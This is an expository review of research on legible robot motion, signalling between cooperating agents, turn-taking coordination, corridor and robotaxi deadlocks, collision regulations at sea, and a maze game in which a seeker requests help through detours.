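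The advantage was less consistent when the targets could run away. Two hunters had to catch seven prey, and each kind of team did 200 runs per grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, teams with a legible leader needed about 90 steps and teams with an efficient one about 113. On the two larger grids, there was no significant difference, and both kinds of team took about 135 steps on one and 315 on the other. Faria and colleagues suggest that an efficient leader's direct pursuit gives the prey less chance to cluster, which makes up for the weaker signal. They propose that a leader should signal while the prey are spread out and hunt efficiently once they start to cluster.

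A partner may also see only part of the route. *Observer-aware planning* handles this by making the mover's reward depend directly on what the observer believes. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends a 2021 model by Miura and Zilberstein to observers with a limited view. The mover knows what its partner can see, so it can work out the partner's belief at every step and plan how to change it.

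In one maze with three possible goals, the observer could see only a single row of squares. An agent heading for the left-hand goal went to the leftmost visible square, stepped out of sight, and came back to the same square several times before going on. Each return made the observer more confident that the agent was heading for the left-hand goal. Each move had a cost of 0.01, and these extra moves raised the total movement cost from 0.13 on the shortest route to 0.15. For the middle goal, it rose from 0.11 to 0.18. The agent didn't do this when the rest of the route was short, presumably because its arrival would soon reveal the goal anyway. In another maze, the observer noticed the agent on visible squares only half the time, so the agent took a longer route with more visible squares.

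The observer in these tests was a mathematical model that assumed the agent was nearly always efficient but occasionally slipped. It could therefore account for the pacing as slips by an agent with a particular goal. A person, however, might well think a robot pacing in and out of a doorway was stuck.

The mazes also show why the mover needs a penalty for moving as well as a reward for informing. In one test, Lepers and colleagues rewarded the agent only for being predictable. It went to a hidden square and chose "down" forever, because the observer, who thought it was somewhere else, kept correctly predicting "down". When they added a small penalty for each move, the agent finished.

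### Legible plans from standard planners

Some tasks, such as loading parcels onto trucks or stacking blocks, require long plans. Programmers often describe these tasks in PDDL, a standard language for listing what each action requires and what it changes. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) find legible plans by using an existing planner to produce up to 200 different plans for the true goal. Their method scores each plan by how well it reveals that goal to a simulated observer, averaged over all the plan's steps, minus a penalty for length. It then picks the plan with the highest score.

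They tested it on ten problems in each of nine domains, with four possible goals per problem and no human observers. The table gives results for five of the domains when the observer saw every action. All figures are multiples of the value for the shortest plan.

| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
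| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A small penalty works well in logistics, where the chosen plan is 43% more legible and only 17% longer. In the grid, the chosen plan is 22% longer but no more legible. The very long plans in the first two rows come from loops of actions that raise the score without bringing the agent closer to its goal, much as extreme bends in a path do. With a penalty ten times as large, the method chose a plan close to the shortest one in every domain.

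Persiani and Hellström also point out that a plan has to be legible on the observer's map, which may differ from the mover's. They describe a robot searching a building while a commander follows its position on a screen that shows no obstacles. The robot drives over some obstacles so that its route points clearly to one room on the commander's map. If it drove around them, the commander might think it had changed destination.

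### Adjustable expressiveness

A robot might need to move very clearly with a new partner, quickly with an experienced one, and ambiguously in front of an opponent. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a system with a legibility setting that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous movement to 1 for the most legible. The system uses diffusion models, which learn to produce examples like their training data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

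The researchers generated curved paths to each goal and scored them by how strongly each position, especially the early ones, indicated the correct goal. They ranked the paths by score and scaled the ranks to between −1 and 1. One diffusion model learned to generate a path for a given number on this scale, and a second learned to convert the path into robot actions.

They tested it only in simulation, on reaching for one of two blocks. As they turned up the legibility setting, the movement became steadily more legible by their own measure. At the most legible setting, the robot reached the right block every time. In the flat version of the task, it scored 1.96 for keeping away from the wrong block for one of the targets. Legibility Diffuser, an earlier system that produces only highly legible movement, scored 1.97, and a diffusion model that ignored legibility scored 1.54. In the three-dimensional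 version, the scores were 3.88, 3.85 and 3.05, in the same order.

Because the setting is based on ranks, the same value can give different levels of clarity in different scenes. A setting of 1 means the clearest path available in that scene, which may still be unclear if the blocks are close together. A setting of 0 means the middle of the ranking. Shi and colleagues describe it as the most predictable movement, but the ranking doesn't guarantee that the middle path is the shortest.

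*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises Legibility Diffuser for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and for needing someone to tune the strength of the exaggeration by hand. The paper's own system can produce either predictable or legible motion. Ideally, such a system would exaggerate only where the straight path is unclear.

### Whether to signal at all

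A signal is worth making only if it changes what the partner does and the team gains more from that change than it loses by signalling. In the earlier example with doors, if the mover walks straight, its partner does best to wait until about the third metre, which saves the team 6 seconds. If the mover goes through (0.8, 0.6), the partner is 90% sure after one metre and can set off then, which saves 10 seconds. At half a metre per second, the detour adds just under 0.6 seconds to the mover's walk, so the team gains about 3.4 seconds compared with walking straight. Going the full metre sideways adds almost 1.8 seconds, so the team gains only 2.2 seconds.

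Now suppose the mover has a heavy load, and each extra metre takes 15 seconds. Even the smaller detour adds 4.2 seconds and saves only 4, so the mover should go straight. It should also go straight if its partner is already 95% sure of the right-hand door, because the partner will set off at once anyway.

People seem to weigh the same two things. In *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions*, Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015) had pairs of people jointly control a movement in a plane, each controlling one dimension. One person, the sender, knew the position of a hidden target that the other, the receiver, wanted to find. The sender could reveal the position through movement, but at a cost. The researchers varied this cost and the receiver's uncertainty.

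Their game theory model predicts two kinds of *equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a *separating equilibrium*, the sender moves differently for different targets, so the receiver can learn where the target is. In a *pooling equilibrium*, the sender moves the same way whatever the target, so the receiver learns nothing. Both kinds occurred, and, as the model predicted, senders signalled less when signalling carried a larger penalty and when receivers were less uncertain at the start. However, the two players had different aims, and partners who share a goal might accept larger penalties.

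Pezzulo and colleagues treat this sensitivity to the partner as part of what distinguishes human signalling. A gazelle shows its strength by leaping, but it may leap whether or not a lion is there to see. A person who exaggerates a movement for a teammate takes into account what the teammate doesn't know. A robot can do the same only if it has a good estimate of its partner's uncertainty.

### Several observers

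An agent may want to reveal its goal to one observer and hide it from another. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) give each observer an area it can see and a weight from −1 (a determined opponent) to 1 (a close ally). The planner tries to make the path legible to allies and illegible to opponents, counting each observer according to its weight. They define illegibility as 1 minus the legibility score.

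Even with a single ally, the planner has to consider what that ally can see. In one test, the path most legible to someone who could see everything went around the ally's area and scored 0.333. The straight path went through the area and scored 0.440. A path planned for that ally scored 0.452.

The planner can deal with an opponent by heading for a false goal while the opponent is watching or by staying out of the opponent's sight. The table gives legibility scores for a test in which an ally and an opponent saw overlapping areas in front of the goals.

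| Path | Ally | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Heads for a false goal | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| Avoids the opponent's area | 0.540 | 0 |

This worked because the mover could inform the ally in a place the opponent couldn't see. In another test, an opponent with a weight of −0.25 could see the ally's entire viewing area. Heading for a false goal lowered the opponent's score from 0.442 to 0.400, but it also lowered the ally's from 0.431 to 0.390. If two observers see the same movement and interpret it the same way, the mover can't inform one without informing the other.

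All the observers in these tests were software models. The score of 0 is probably too optimistic, because Yammanuru and colleagues assume that an opponent who never sees the mover learns nothing. In the mazes of Lepers and colleagues, the observer also learns from not seeing the agent. For example, a guard who knows that every route to a room passes their post can rule out that room if nobody comes by. False goals may also stop working, because an opponent who has seen the same trick several times may learn to expect it.

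## What happens when both agents signal and interpret at once

When two robots carry a table together, each moves while watching the other, and either one's movement may be a response to the other's. Each robot then has to work out how much of its partner's movement comes from what the partner can see, and how much is a reaction to the robot's own last move.

### The regress

Suppose there is no pillar, but both carriers reason like the rear robot in the earlier example, and each starts with a 20% estimate that its partner can see one on the left. The front robot hits a bump and lurches to the right, so the rear robot raises its estimate to 69% and swerves right as well. The front robot doesn't know that its own lurch caused the swerve, so it takes the swerve as a sign of a pillar that only the rear robot can see, and moves further right. The rear robot counts this as a second independent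 swerve and raises its estimate to 95%, although neither robot has seen a pillar.

When its partner reacted to its movement, the rear robot mistakenly treated the reaction as new evidence. To avoid this, the rear robot would have to know how strongly its partner responds to swerves. That depends on how the partner interprets them, which depends on how the partner thinks the rear robot interprets them, and so on.

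Losey and colleagues express this regress as a pair of equations. In simplified form, a robot that wants to act as well as a fully informed team should choose its action with probability

P(my action) ∝ Σ P\*(my action | what I see, what you see) · P(your action | what you see, my action) · P(what you see)

The sum covers everything the partner might be seeing. P\* is the policy of a robot that knows what both robots see, the middle term is the partner's policy, and the last term is a prior. The partner's policy has an equation of the same form with "I" and "you" exchanged, so each robot needs the other's solution before it can find its own.

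### Taking turns

Losey and colleagues avoid this circularity by giving each robot a role. A *speaker* acts only on what it sees, averaging over what its partner might be seeing. A *listener* assumes that its partner is a speaker. This assumption removes "my action" from the middle term, leaving P(your action | what you see), which the listener can calculate directly.

If the front robot in the example is the speaker, its movements can't be replies to the rear robot. After the bump, the front robot returns to its course, and the rear robot lowers its estimate again.

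A speaker ignores even what it learned while listening, so a robot that has just learned of a pillar will act on its next speaking turn as if it hadn't. Short turns limit the damage. The robots must also agree beforehand who speaks first and how long a turn lasts. They need no signals to swap roles, but according to the Stanford AI Lab post on the research, they need a clock that both can read. If their clocks drifted apart by a whole turn, both would speak at once and ignore each other, then both would listen at once and start hearing echoes again.

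### What alternating roles can achieve

Losey and colleagues prove that two robots that swap roles fast enough can match a centralised team, in which each robot knows everything that both can see. Their proof requires a different action for every situation a robot might see, so that the listener can infer the situation from the action.

An action chosen to inform may be the wrong one for the task, but the robot can compensate on its next turn as listener. Suppose the front robot's best push is 3 newtons to the right, but it must push with 5 newtons to convey where its pillar is. It pushes with 5 newtons while speaking and 3 + (3 − 5) = 1 newton while listening, an average of 3. If the turns are short, the table moves almost as if the robot had pushed with 3 newtons all along.

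The proof extends to larger teams in which one robot listens at a time while all the others speak. But each robot then has to correct for many speaking turns in a single listening turn. In a team of ten, the same robot would have to push 15 newtons to the left whenever it listened. Real motors and the table can only handle so much force, so this version is probably of little practical use for big teams.

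Fixed roles can fail even when the speaker's actions are perfectly clear. In one example, two robots have to bring two quantities, s₁ and s₂, to zero. The quantities change at these rates:

ds₁/dt = s₁ + s₂

ds₂/dt = s₂ + a₁

Robot 1 sees only s₁ and robot 2 sees only s₂. Only robot 1's action, a₁, affects the system. The system is controllable, meaning a suitable a₁ could bring both s₁ and s₂ to zero from any starting point.

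If robot 1 is always the speaker, its action can depend only on s₁. With a linear controller, a₁ = −k·s₁ for some number k, and the system follows the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−k, 1). The eigenvalues, which determine how fast disturbances grow or shrink, are 1 ± √(−k). The system settles only if both have negative real parts. If k is zero or positive, the square root has no real part, so both eigenvalues have real part 1. If k is negative, one eigenvalue is greater than 1. So no choice of k stabilizes the system, and some disturbances grow by a factor of at least 2.7 in each unit of time.

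Robot 2 knows both quantities, because it sees s₂ and can infer s₁ from its partner's action, but it can't use that knowledge. Reversing the roles permanently would fix this system. Robot 1 would then learn s₂ as well, and a₁ = −4s₁ − 4s₂ would bring both quantities to zero. In the table task, though, each robot needs something that only the other can see, so both have to listen some of the time.

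### Why a speaker should act less randomly

A good policy can be partly random. For example, a centralised team might pass an obstacle on the right 30% of the time and on the left otherwise. A speaker that copies this randomness is harder to understand, because the listener can't tell random variation from a response to something in the room.

For linear systems with normally distributed randomness, Losey and colleagues calculate how much the speaker should vary its actions for the pair to stay as close as possible to the centralised policy:

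speaker's variance = w₁² · K₁₁²w₂² ÷ (K₁₁²w₂² + K₂₁²w₁²)

Here w₁² and w₂² are the variances of the speaker's and the listener's actions in the centralised policy. K₁₁ is how strongly the speaker's action responds to what the speaker sees, and K₂₁ is how strongly the listener's action should respond to that same observation. If all four equal 1, the speaker should halve its variance. If the listener has no use for the information, K₂₁ is 0 and the speaker can be as random as it is in the centralised policy. The listener keeps its full variance because nobody is interpreting its actions during that turn.

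Like legible movement, this gives up some fidelity to the task for clarity, but the speaker makes its path more consistent and doesn't have to bend it.

### Tests against messages

The simulated table task described earlier also had a version without noise, in which all obstacles were the same known size. A single action could then fully convey the position of the nearest obstacle. The results table shows the share of 1,000 random rooms in which each team reached the goal.

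| Obstacles | Swap every step | Swap every 4 steps | Swap every 16 steps | Fixed speaker and listener | Both always speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5% | 91.4% | 82.7% | 87.2% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 78.6% | 65.6% | 73.5% | 54.5% |
| 8 | 92.4% | 58.6% | 43.4% | 53.9% | 30.5% |

Teams that sent messages did almost exactly as well as teams that swapped roles equally often. With eight obstacles, performance was 34 percentage points lower when teams swapped every four steps instead of every step. Teams that swapped every 16 steps did worse than teams that never swapped, possibly because the table changed course each time a different robot took the lead.

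Messages always had a small advantage when the size of the obstacles varied. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, teams reached the goal about 80% of the time whether they sent a message every four steps or swapped roles every four steps.

Losey and colleagues also prove that sensor noise leaves the team's average action correct, as long as the errors don't lean in one direction. This doesn't guarantee success, because a table that is in the right place on average can still hit a pillar. In the earlier version of the task, noise of only about 10% cut success with eight obstacles from 92.4% to 51.2% for teams that swapped roles every step, and teams that used noisy messages did little better.

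The researchers then had two robot arms, controlled by separate computers, place a rod on a table. Each arm could see only one of two obstacles. One arm planned to move the rod forwards and the other planned to move it backwards. When the arms swapped speaking and listening roles every half second, they got the rod past both obstacles and pulled against each other less than when they acted independently. When both arms always spoke, or one always spoke and the other always listened, the rod hit the obstacle that only the left arm could see. The demonstration used one arrangement of obstacles and did not include a team that could send messages.

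### Planning around a partner's learning

*Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024) stops the regress in another way. It studies groups in which one agent knows its own intent and the others are uncertain about it. The uncertain agents act while they learn, unlike the observers in most research on legible movement. At every step, they assume that the certain agent is behaving normally for the intent they currently attribute to it, and they correct their estimate if its action surprises them. The certain agent knows that they learn this way and plans its movements accordingly.

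In one test, two robot arms had to lift a pot by its handles. The left arm was aiming for the lower handle, but the right arm initially estimated that its partner was aiming for the middle. After each movement, the right arm shifted its estimate part of the way towards the target that would explain the movement.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the right arm's estimate of the left arm's target starts at 0, the true target is 1, and the right arm corrects a fifth of its error after each movement. If the left arm moves normally, the estimate goes to 0.2, then 0.36, and reaches 0.89 after ten movements. If the left arm makes its first movement as if its target were 3, the estimate goes to 0.6 after that one movement. In the experiment, the left arm exaggerated its motion when the researchers gave more weight to demonstrating intent, and the right arm learned faster. Computing each action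 took less than 0.1 seconds.

Exaggeration works here because the right arm does not account for it. If it did, it would discount the movement, the left arm would have to exaggerate more, and the regress would return.

Li and colleagues prove that, for linear systems that meet some conditions, the certain agent can shrink its partners' error by at least a constant factor at every step. In the proof, the agent moves as it normally would for its true target, so the guarantee doesn't depend on exaggeration. The evidence that exaggeration speeds up learning comes from the experiments.

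The agent that knows the goal sometimes does best by leaving its partner's mistake uncorrected. In a task modelled on a person and a robot moving furniture, the agent playing the person was rewarded only for the task, not for being understood. The furniture started at an angle of about 35°. When the agent wanted it at 17°, it left the robot's belief wrong for longer than an agent that didn't plan around the robot's learning. When it wanted the furniture at 63°, teaching the robot was worthwhile because the furniture had much further to turn.

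Li and colleagues also prove that a certain agent can sometimes do better than if its partners had known its intent from the start. Partners who knew its intent would already have correct beliefs, so the extra gain can only come from moving their beliefs away from the truth. The agents in these games may have partly competing aims. Two carriers who only want to get a table across the room have little reason to mislead each other, but a driver trying to merge ahead of another car might have more.

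The method requires every agent to know which one is certain. The certain agent must also know what its partners believe at the start and how they learn, though Li and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning would make errors about this less harmful. Two strangers who meet head-on have none of this knowledge.

### Two agents in a corridor

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor that is wide enough for them to pass. Each can move to the north wall or the south wall. They get past each other if they choose different walls, but have to try again if they choose the same one.

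If each robot picks a wall by tossing a coin, they choose the same wall half the time. The probability that they are still blocked after k tries is 2^−k, which is about 3% after five tries and 0.1% after ten. On average, they need two tries.

Suppose both robots follow the rule "if blocked, change walls". If they start at the north wall, they both move to the south wall, then both move back, and so on indefinitely. Each robot sees the mirror image of what the other sees, so the rule sends both to the same wall, where they block each other again. Inferring intent doesn't help if both do it the same way, because each may predict that the other will stay put, move aside, and find that the other has moved too.

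Two robots that meet head-on can pass each other if both follow the deterministic rule "keep to your right", because their right-hand sides are at opposite walls. The rule doesn't help in a passage only one robot wide, where one of them has to back out. If both robots followed the rule "if blocked, reverse a little and try again" there, they would back up together and then move forward together for ever.

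### Breaking the tie

A priority rule can settle which robot gives way. For example, the robot nearer to a passing place could reverse. This works if one is 5 metres away and the other 20. If the distances are 10 and 11 metres and each robot's estimate can be 2 metres out, both may conclude that the other is nearer, and neither will move. A good priority rule therefore depends on something both can observe reliably, such as which one is going uphill.

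Robots that choose at random don't have to agree about what they observe, but their choices have to be independent. Two copies of a program that start from the same random seed will make the same choices and stay stuck.

Robots that watch each other can clash much less often than robots that choose at random without watching. Suppose each waits for a random time of up to 4 seconds, then moves to a random wall unless it has already seen the other move, in which case it takes the opposite wall. If it takes half a second to recognise a move, there is a 23% chance that both set off before either can react. They choose the same wall in half of those cases, so the risk of a clash is about 12% instead of 50%. The first robot moves after 1.3 seconds on average.

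A larger movement is quicker to recognise. The risk falls to about 5% if a decisive sidestep takes 0.2 seconds to recognise, and rises to 30% if a hesitant one takes 1.5 seconds. The robot that moves first also has to stick to its choice, because a partner that has already adjusted will be in the way if the first robot changes direction.

In a one-lane passage, committing to go first is more dangerous than committing to yield, because the robots may collide if both go first but only lose time if both yield. They still need a way to avoid yielding to each other indefinitely.

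### The rule at sea

Ships face the same problem, and the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, adopted in 1972, combine priority rules with requirements for clear movement. Rule 8, in the U.S. Coast Guard's edition, requires any change of course or speed made to avoid a collision to be "large enough to be readily apparent to another vessel", if circumstances allow. Ships should also avoid a succession of small changes, act in ample time, and keep checking that the manoeuvre is working until the other vessel is past and clear.

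Suppose a ship that needs to turn 30° does so in six steps of 5°. Each step could look like a correction for wind or current, and an officer watching on radar might not notice a turn until the last few steps. A single turn of 30° is hard to mistake for anything else, and it leaves the other ship more time to respond.

Other rules specify which vessel should turn. In a narrow channel, each vessel stays as close to the starboard (right-hand) side as is safe. When two sailing vessels approach each other with the wind on different sides, the one with the wind on its port (left) side keeps clear. If both have the wind on the same side, the one further upwind keeps clear.

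A sailor can't always tell which side of another boat the wind is on. The regulations therefore require a sailor with the wind on the port side to keep clear of an upwind vessel when in doubt. Sometimes both boats turn away when only one needed to. At sea that is usually harmless, and much safer than both holding their course.

Ships coordinate through sound as well as movement. The regulations provide sound signals for overtaking in a channel and for expressing doubt about another vessel's intentions.

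### Driverless cars face to face

Driverless cars now meet on streets where the usual rules don't settle who goes first. DM News's *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a video of two Waymo robotaxis on a street with room for only one. Both hesitated and repeatedly tried to edge past each other. The person who posted the video called it "10 minutes of amusement". If both cars had the same software, each faced another car in nearly the mirror image of its own situation, as in the corridor.

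The problem can also occur when the two agents run different software. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react* describes Tesla and Waymo cars taking five minutes to settle which would go first through a narrow opening in Austin.

In October 2026, a video from Austin showed a Waymo and a car from Amazon's Zoox stuck head-on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, with a Tesla Cybercab also caught in the deadlock. According to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news report on the video, the person filming said that the Waymo kept inching forward while the Cybercab reversed to make room, then went back and forth without breaking the deadlock. The report adds that cars from different companies can't send each other messages, and that human drivers would resolve the situation with eye contact or a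 gesture.

These movements are close to what Rule 8 tells ships to avoid. A car that inches forward might be claiming the road, testing whether the other will yield, or just getting a better view. A car that reverses and then comes forward again cancels the signal it gave by reversing. The Cybercab's intent would have been much clearer if it had backed all the way to a gap and stayed there, though the video doesn't show whether one was available.

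In *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) suggests that developers trained these cars to cope with the erratic behaviour of human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in different ways. If so, a car's model of the mover may be wrong when the mover is another robotaxi. This is plausible, but a video can't confirm it because it shows only where the cars went, not what their software inferred.

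Some apparent standoffs have other causes. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. ABC30 reported in *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) that two of them seemed to have hit each other and that the third appeared to have stopped when it sensed them. Waymo said in a statement, reported in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, that two cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The cars may have misjudged each other's movements before the contact, but afterwards they were responding to a collision rather than negotiating who should pass.

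In November 2026, a Waymo in Austin turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos, as Alvarez (2026) describes in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*. Drivers normally don't have to negotiate when everyone keeps to the correct lane. Once one car is in the wrong lane, the others have to infer what it will do next, and predictions based on the usual rules are likely to be wrong.

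People film and share encounters like these because they are strange, so the clips don't indicate how often cars get stuck. Research has been little help on this question so far. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications on driving with several agents, including work on inferring intent from trajectories, and found that most evaluation still takes place in simulation, on curated benchmarks or offline.

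## Asking for help in a maze by taking detours

Chen and colleagues studied requests made by detour in a maze game based on *Gnomes at Night*, a cooperative board game for children. Two players look at opposite sides of an upright board and move a magnetic gnome through a maze, but the two sides have different walls. According to the University of Waterloo's short guide to the game, *Gnomes at Night*, players have to tell each other which way to move the gnome to get around walls that only one of them can see.

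In the computer version, the players share one token on a grid and can't talk. The *seeker* knows where the treasure is and the *helper* doesn't, so the seeker is the mover and the helper is the observer. Each player knows only its own walls and can move the token through its partner's. The seeker starts and may make several moves before handing control to the helper, which makes one move and hands control back. In one maze, the seeker starts inside a T-shaped enclosure that it can't leave on its own. The helper has no wall there and could free it with a single move to the right, but it first has to work out that the seeker wants this.

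Inverse planning is little use here, because the helper can't calculate the seeker's shortest paths without knowing the seeker's walls. The helper also can't try every possible layout, because a 9 × 9 grid has 144 borders between neighbouring squares, and any of them may have a wall, which gives more than 10⁴³ layouts. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the seeker a code made of detours and had the helper learn it.

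### How the seeker plans

The seeker plans its route with a modified version of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A\* repeatedly extends the unfinished route with the lowest estimated total length. This estimate is the number of moves made so far plus a guess at the number still needed. Here, the guess is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the token and the treasure.

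An ordinary planner would treat the seeker's own walls as impassable. This one allows routes through them, because the helper may be able to make the move, but it adds a penalty for each crossing:

priority = moves so far + penalty × own walls crossed + columns and rows still to go

Suppose the penalty is 10. A route of 6 moves that crosses one of the seeker's walls then counts as 16 moves. The seeker will ask for help if the shortest way around takes 20 moves, but will go around by itself if it takes 14.

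The planner rules out any crossing where the seeker believes the helper has a wall too. At first the seeker knows of no such walls, so it assumes the helper can move anywhere. It follows its route as far as the first of its own walls, makes the detour that signals the move it needs, and ends its turn. If the helper then makes a different move, the seeker assumes one of the helper's walls blocked the requested move, adds that wall to its memory, and plans a new route.

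### How the helper decodes a detour

The helper assumes that the seeker takes the shortest path whenever it doesn't need help. Any extra moves must then be part of a request.

Suppose the seeker moves the token up two squares, meets a wall on its right, and wants the helper to move the token right. Suppose also a simple made-up code in which a step in one direction and straight back is a request for a move in the opposite direction, so "left, right" means "move right". The seeker's whole turn is up, up, left, right.

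The helper first finds the shortest path from the square where the turn began to the square where it ended, using only squares the token visited during the turn. It doesn't need to know the seeker's walls for this, because the token has just moved between those squares. The shortest path is "up, up". The helper removes these moves, which leaves the segment "left, right".

The helper then checks this segment with four small automata, one for each direction it could move in. A *deterministic finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads a sequence one item at a time. Each item takes it from its current state to exactly one next state, and it accepts the sequence if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. This is the automaton for "right" in the made-up code:

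| Current state | Next state after "left" | Next state after "right" | Next state after "up" or "down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Halfway | Dead end | Dead end |
| Halfway | Dead end | Accepting | Dead end |
| Accepting | Halfway | Dead end | Dead end |
| Dead end | Dead end | Dead end | Dead end |

The segment takes the automaton for "right" from the start to the halfway state and then to the accepting state. The automaton for "left" rejects the segment because it doesn't begin with a step to the right, and the other two reject it because it doesn't begin with a vertical step. The helper counts one vote for "right" and none for the other directions. It then checks its own walls and moves the token right if nothing is in the way.

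An automaton can accept many different sequences, so the seeker can ask for the same direction in several ways. A practical code needs these alternatives because a wall on the seeker's left, for example, would block the step that asks for "right". A long turn may contain several separate segments. The helper runs each one through every automaton and picks the direction with the most votes, breaking ties arbitrarily. Running the automata separately keeps the calculation small. Four automata with four states each have 16 states in total, while a single combined machine might need 4⁴ = 256.

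If the helper has a wall on its right, it resets the votes for "right" to zero. All four directions are then tied at zero, so the helper chooses arbitrarily. The seeker sees that the token hasn't gone right and records a wall, which makes the helper's move a cue for the seeker. But the seeker would record the same wall if the helper had misread the request.

The scheme also depends on the seeker moving without error. If the seeker drifted one square to the left by mistake and then corrected itself, the helper would interpret this as a request to move right. In the experiments, the seeker knows its own walls and moves exactly as planned, so it never takes an accidental detour.

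### Learning the code from yes and no

The helper learns its automata with L\*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown automaton by asking a teacher questions. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, describes the two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether the automaton should accept a sequence of its choice. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher replies with a counterexample, a sequence that the learner's automaton gets wrong.

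With both kinds of question, the learner finds the right automaton after a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size and the size of the counterexamples. According to University of Warsaw lecture notes, membership queries alone can never identify the automaton, because infinitely many sets of sequences fit any finite list of answers. For example, a learner that knows only that "left, right" means "move right" can't tell whether "left, right, left, right" also means "move right".

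In the maze, the seeker teaches the helper by making a series of moves to convey a particular request. The helper extracts the segments from these moves, guesses an action and performs it, and the seeker replies "yes" or "no". After a "yes", the helper treats the segments as sequences that the automaton for the guessed action should accept and the other three automata should reject. After a "no", it learns only that the automaton for the guessed action should reject them.

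Unlike in standard L\*, the seeker chooses the sequences, so the helper can't ask about the ones it is least sure of. The seeker also can't answer equivalence queries, because its code exists only as part of its rule for moving and it has no separate automata to compare with the helper's. Chen and colleagues instead have the helper make a limited number of further membership queries and accept whatever automata it has at the end. L\* is no longer guaranteed to find the right automaton.

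The helper trained on 100 trajectories from 9 × 9 mazes and learned the code only partly. Training took less than 0.4 seconds on average. Chen and colleagues measured how well it learned the code by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of sequences that both the learned and the intended automaton accept, divided by the number that at least one accepts. The scores were 0.80 for "right", 0.67 for "left" and 0.58 for both "up" and "down". For example, if two automata accept 15 sequences each and 11 of these are the same, they accept 19 different sequences in all, and the score is 11/19, or 0.58.

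A helper with such automata can still play well. The score weights every sequence equally, including ones the seeker rarely or never makes, and mistakes about those do little harm. The helper's own walls also rule out some of its wrong guesses.

### Results in the mazes

Chen and colleagues tested the team in 9 × 9 and 12 × 12 mazes. For each size, they used ten layouts that the helper hadn't seen in training and put the treasure in five different places in each. They ran 100 trials in each of these 50 configurations. A trial succeeded if the token reached the treasure within 300 steps in the smaller mazes or 600 in the larger ones. The table gives the average success rates.

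| Maze size | No coordination | Movement only | Direct messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 28.6% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| 12 × 12 | 17.7% | 90.5% | 98.0% |

Coordinating through movement closed 94% of the performance gap between no coordination and direct messages in the smaller mazes and 91% in the larger ones. The helper did as well in the larger mazes as in the size it had trained on, because its automata take only the seeker's moves as input and a request consists of the same moves in any maze.

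Asking by detour took more steps than asking directly. If we compare a random small-maze result from the movement-only team with one from the direct-message team, there is an 88% chance that the movement-only team took more steps. For the larger mazes, the chance is 91%. The movement-only team was still significantly faster than the team with no coordination.

In the larger mazes, the movement-only team failed in 9.5% of trials, almost five times as often as the team with messages (2.0%). The gap looks much smaller when measured by success rates, and the difference in those rates was not statistically significant in either the larger mazes (p = 0.102) or the smaller ones (p = 0.477). Chen and colleagues describe movement as comparable to direct messages partly for this reason, but a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the two are equal, since the test may have had too little data.

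The published figures also imply that the failures were concentrated in a few configurations. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the success rates of all the configurations. In the larger mazes, the test could have produced the reported result only if 94 of the 100 success rates were identical, and the averages are so high that those 94 must all have been 100%. The movement-only team must therefore have succeeded in every trial in 45 of the 50 configurations, but in only 27 of the 500 trials in the other five. The team with messages must have succeeded in every trial in 49 configurations and in only one of the 100 trials in the last. In the smaller mazes, the same reasoning implies that the movement-only team succeeded in every trial in 45 configurations and the team with messages did so in 47.

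A 90% success rate here means that the team always succeeded in nine configurations out of ten and almost always failed in the other, where trying again would hardly have helped. Because results varied so little within each configuration, repeating it 100 times added little evidence. The comparison in the larger mazes is therefore effectively between 45 successful configurations out of 50 for movement and 49 out of 50 for the alternative. A 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of movement to about 20 points against it. The true interval is probably wider, because the 50 configurations share only ten layouts.

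To show that movement works as well as messages, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they would accept, such as 5 points, and then test enough mazes to rule out anything larger. They could also compare the two teams maze by maze, since both played the same ones. The Mann-Whitney test treats the two teams' results as unrelated samples, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

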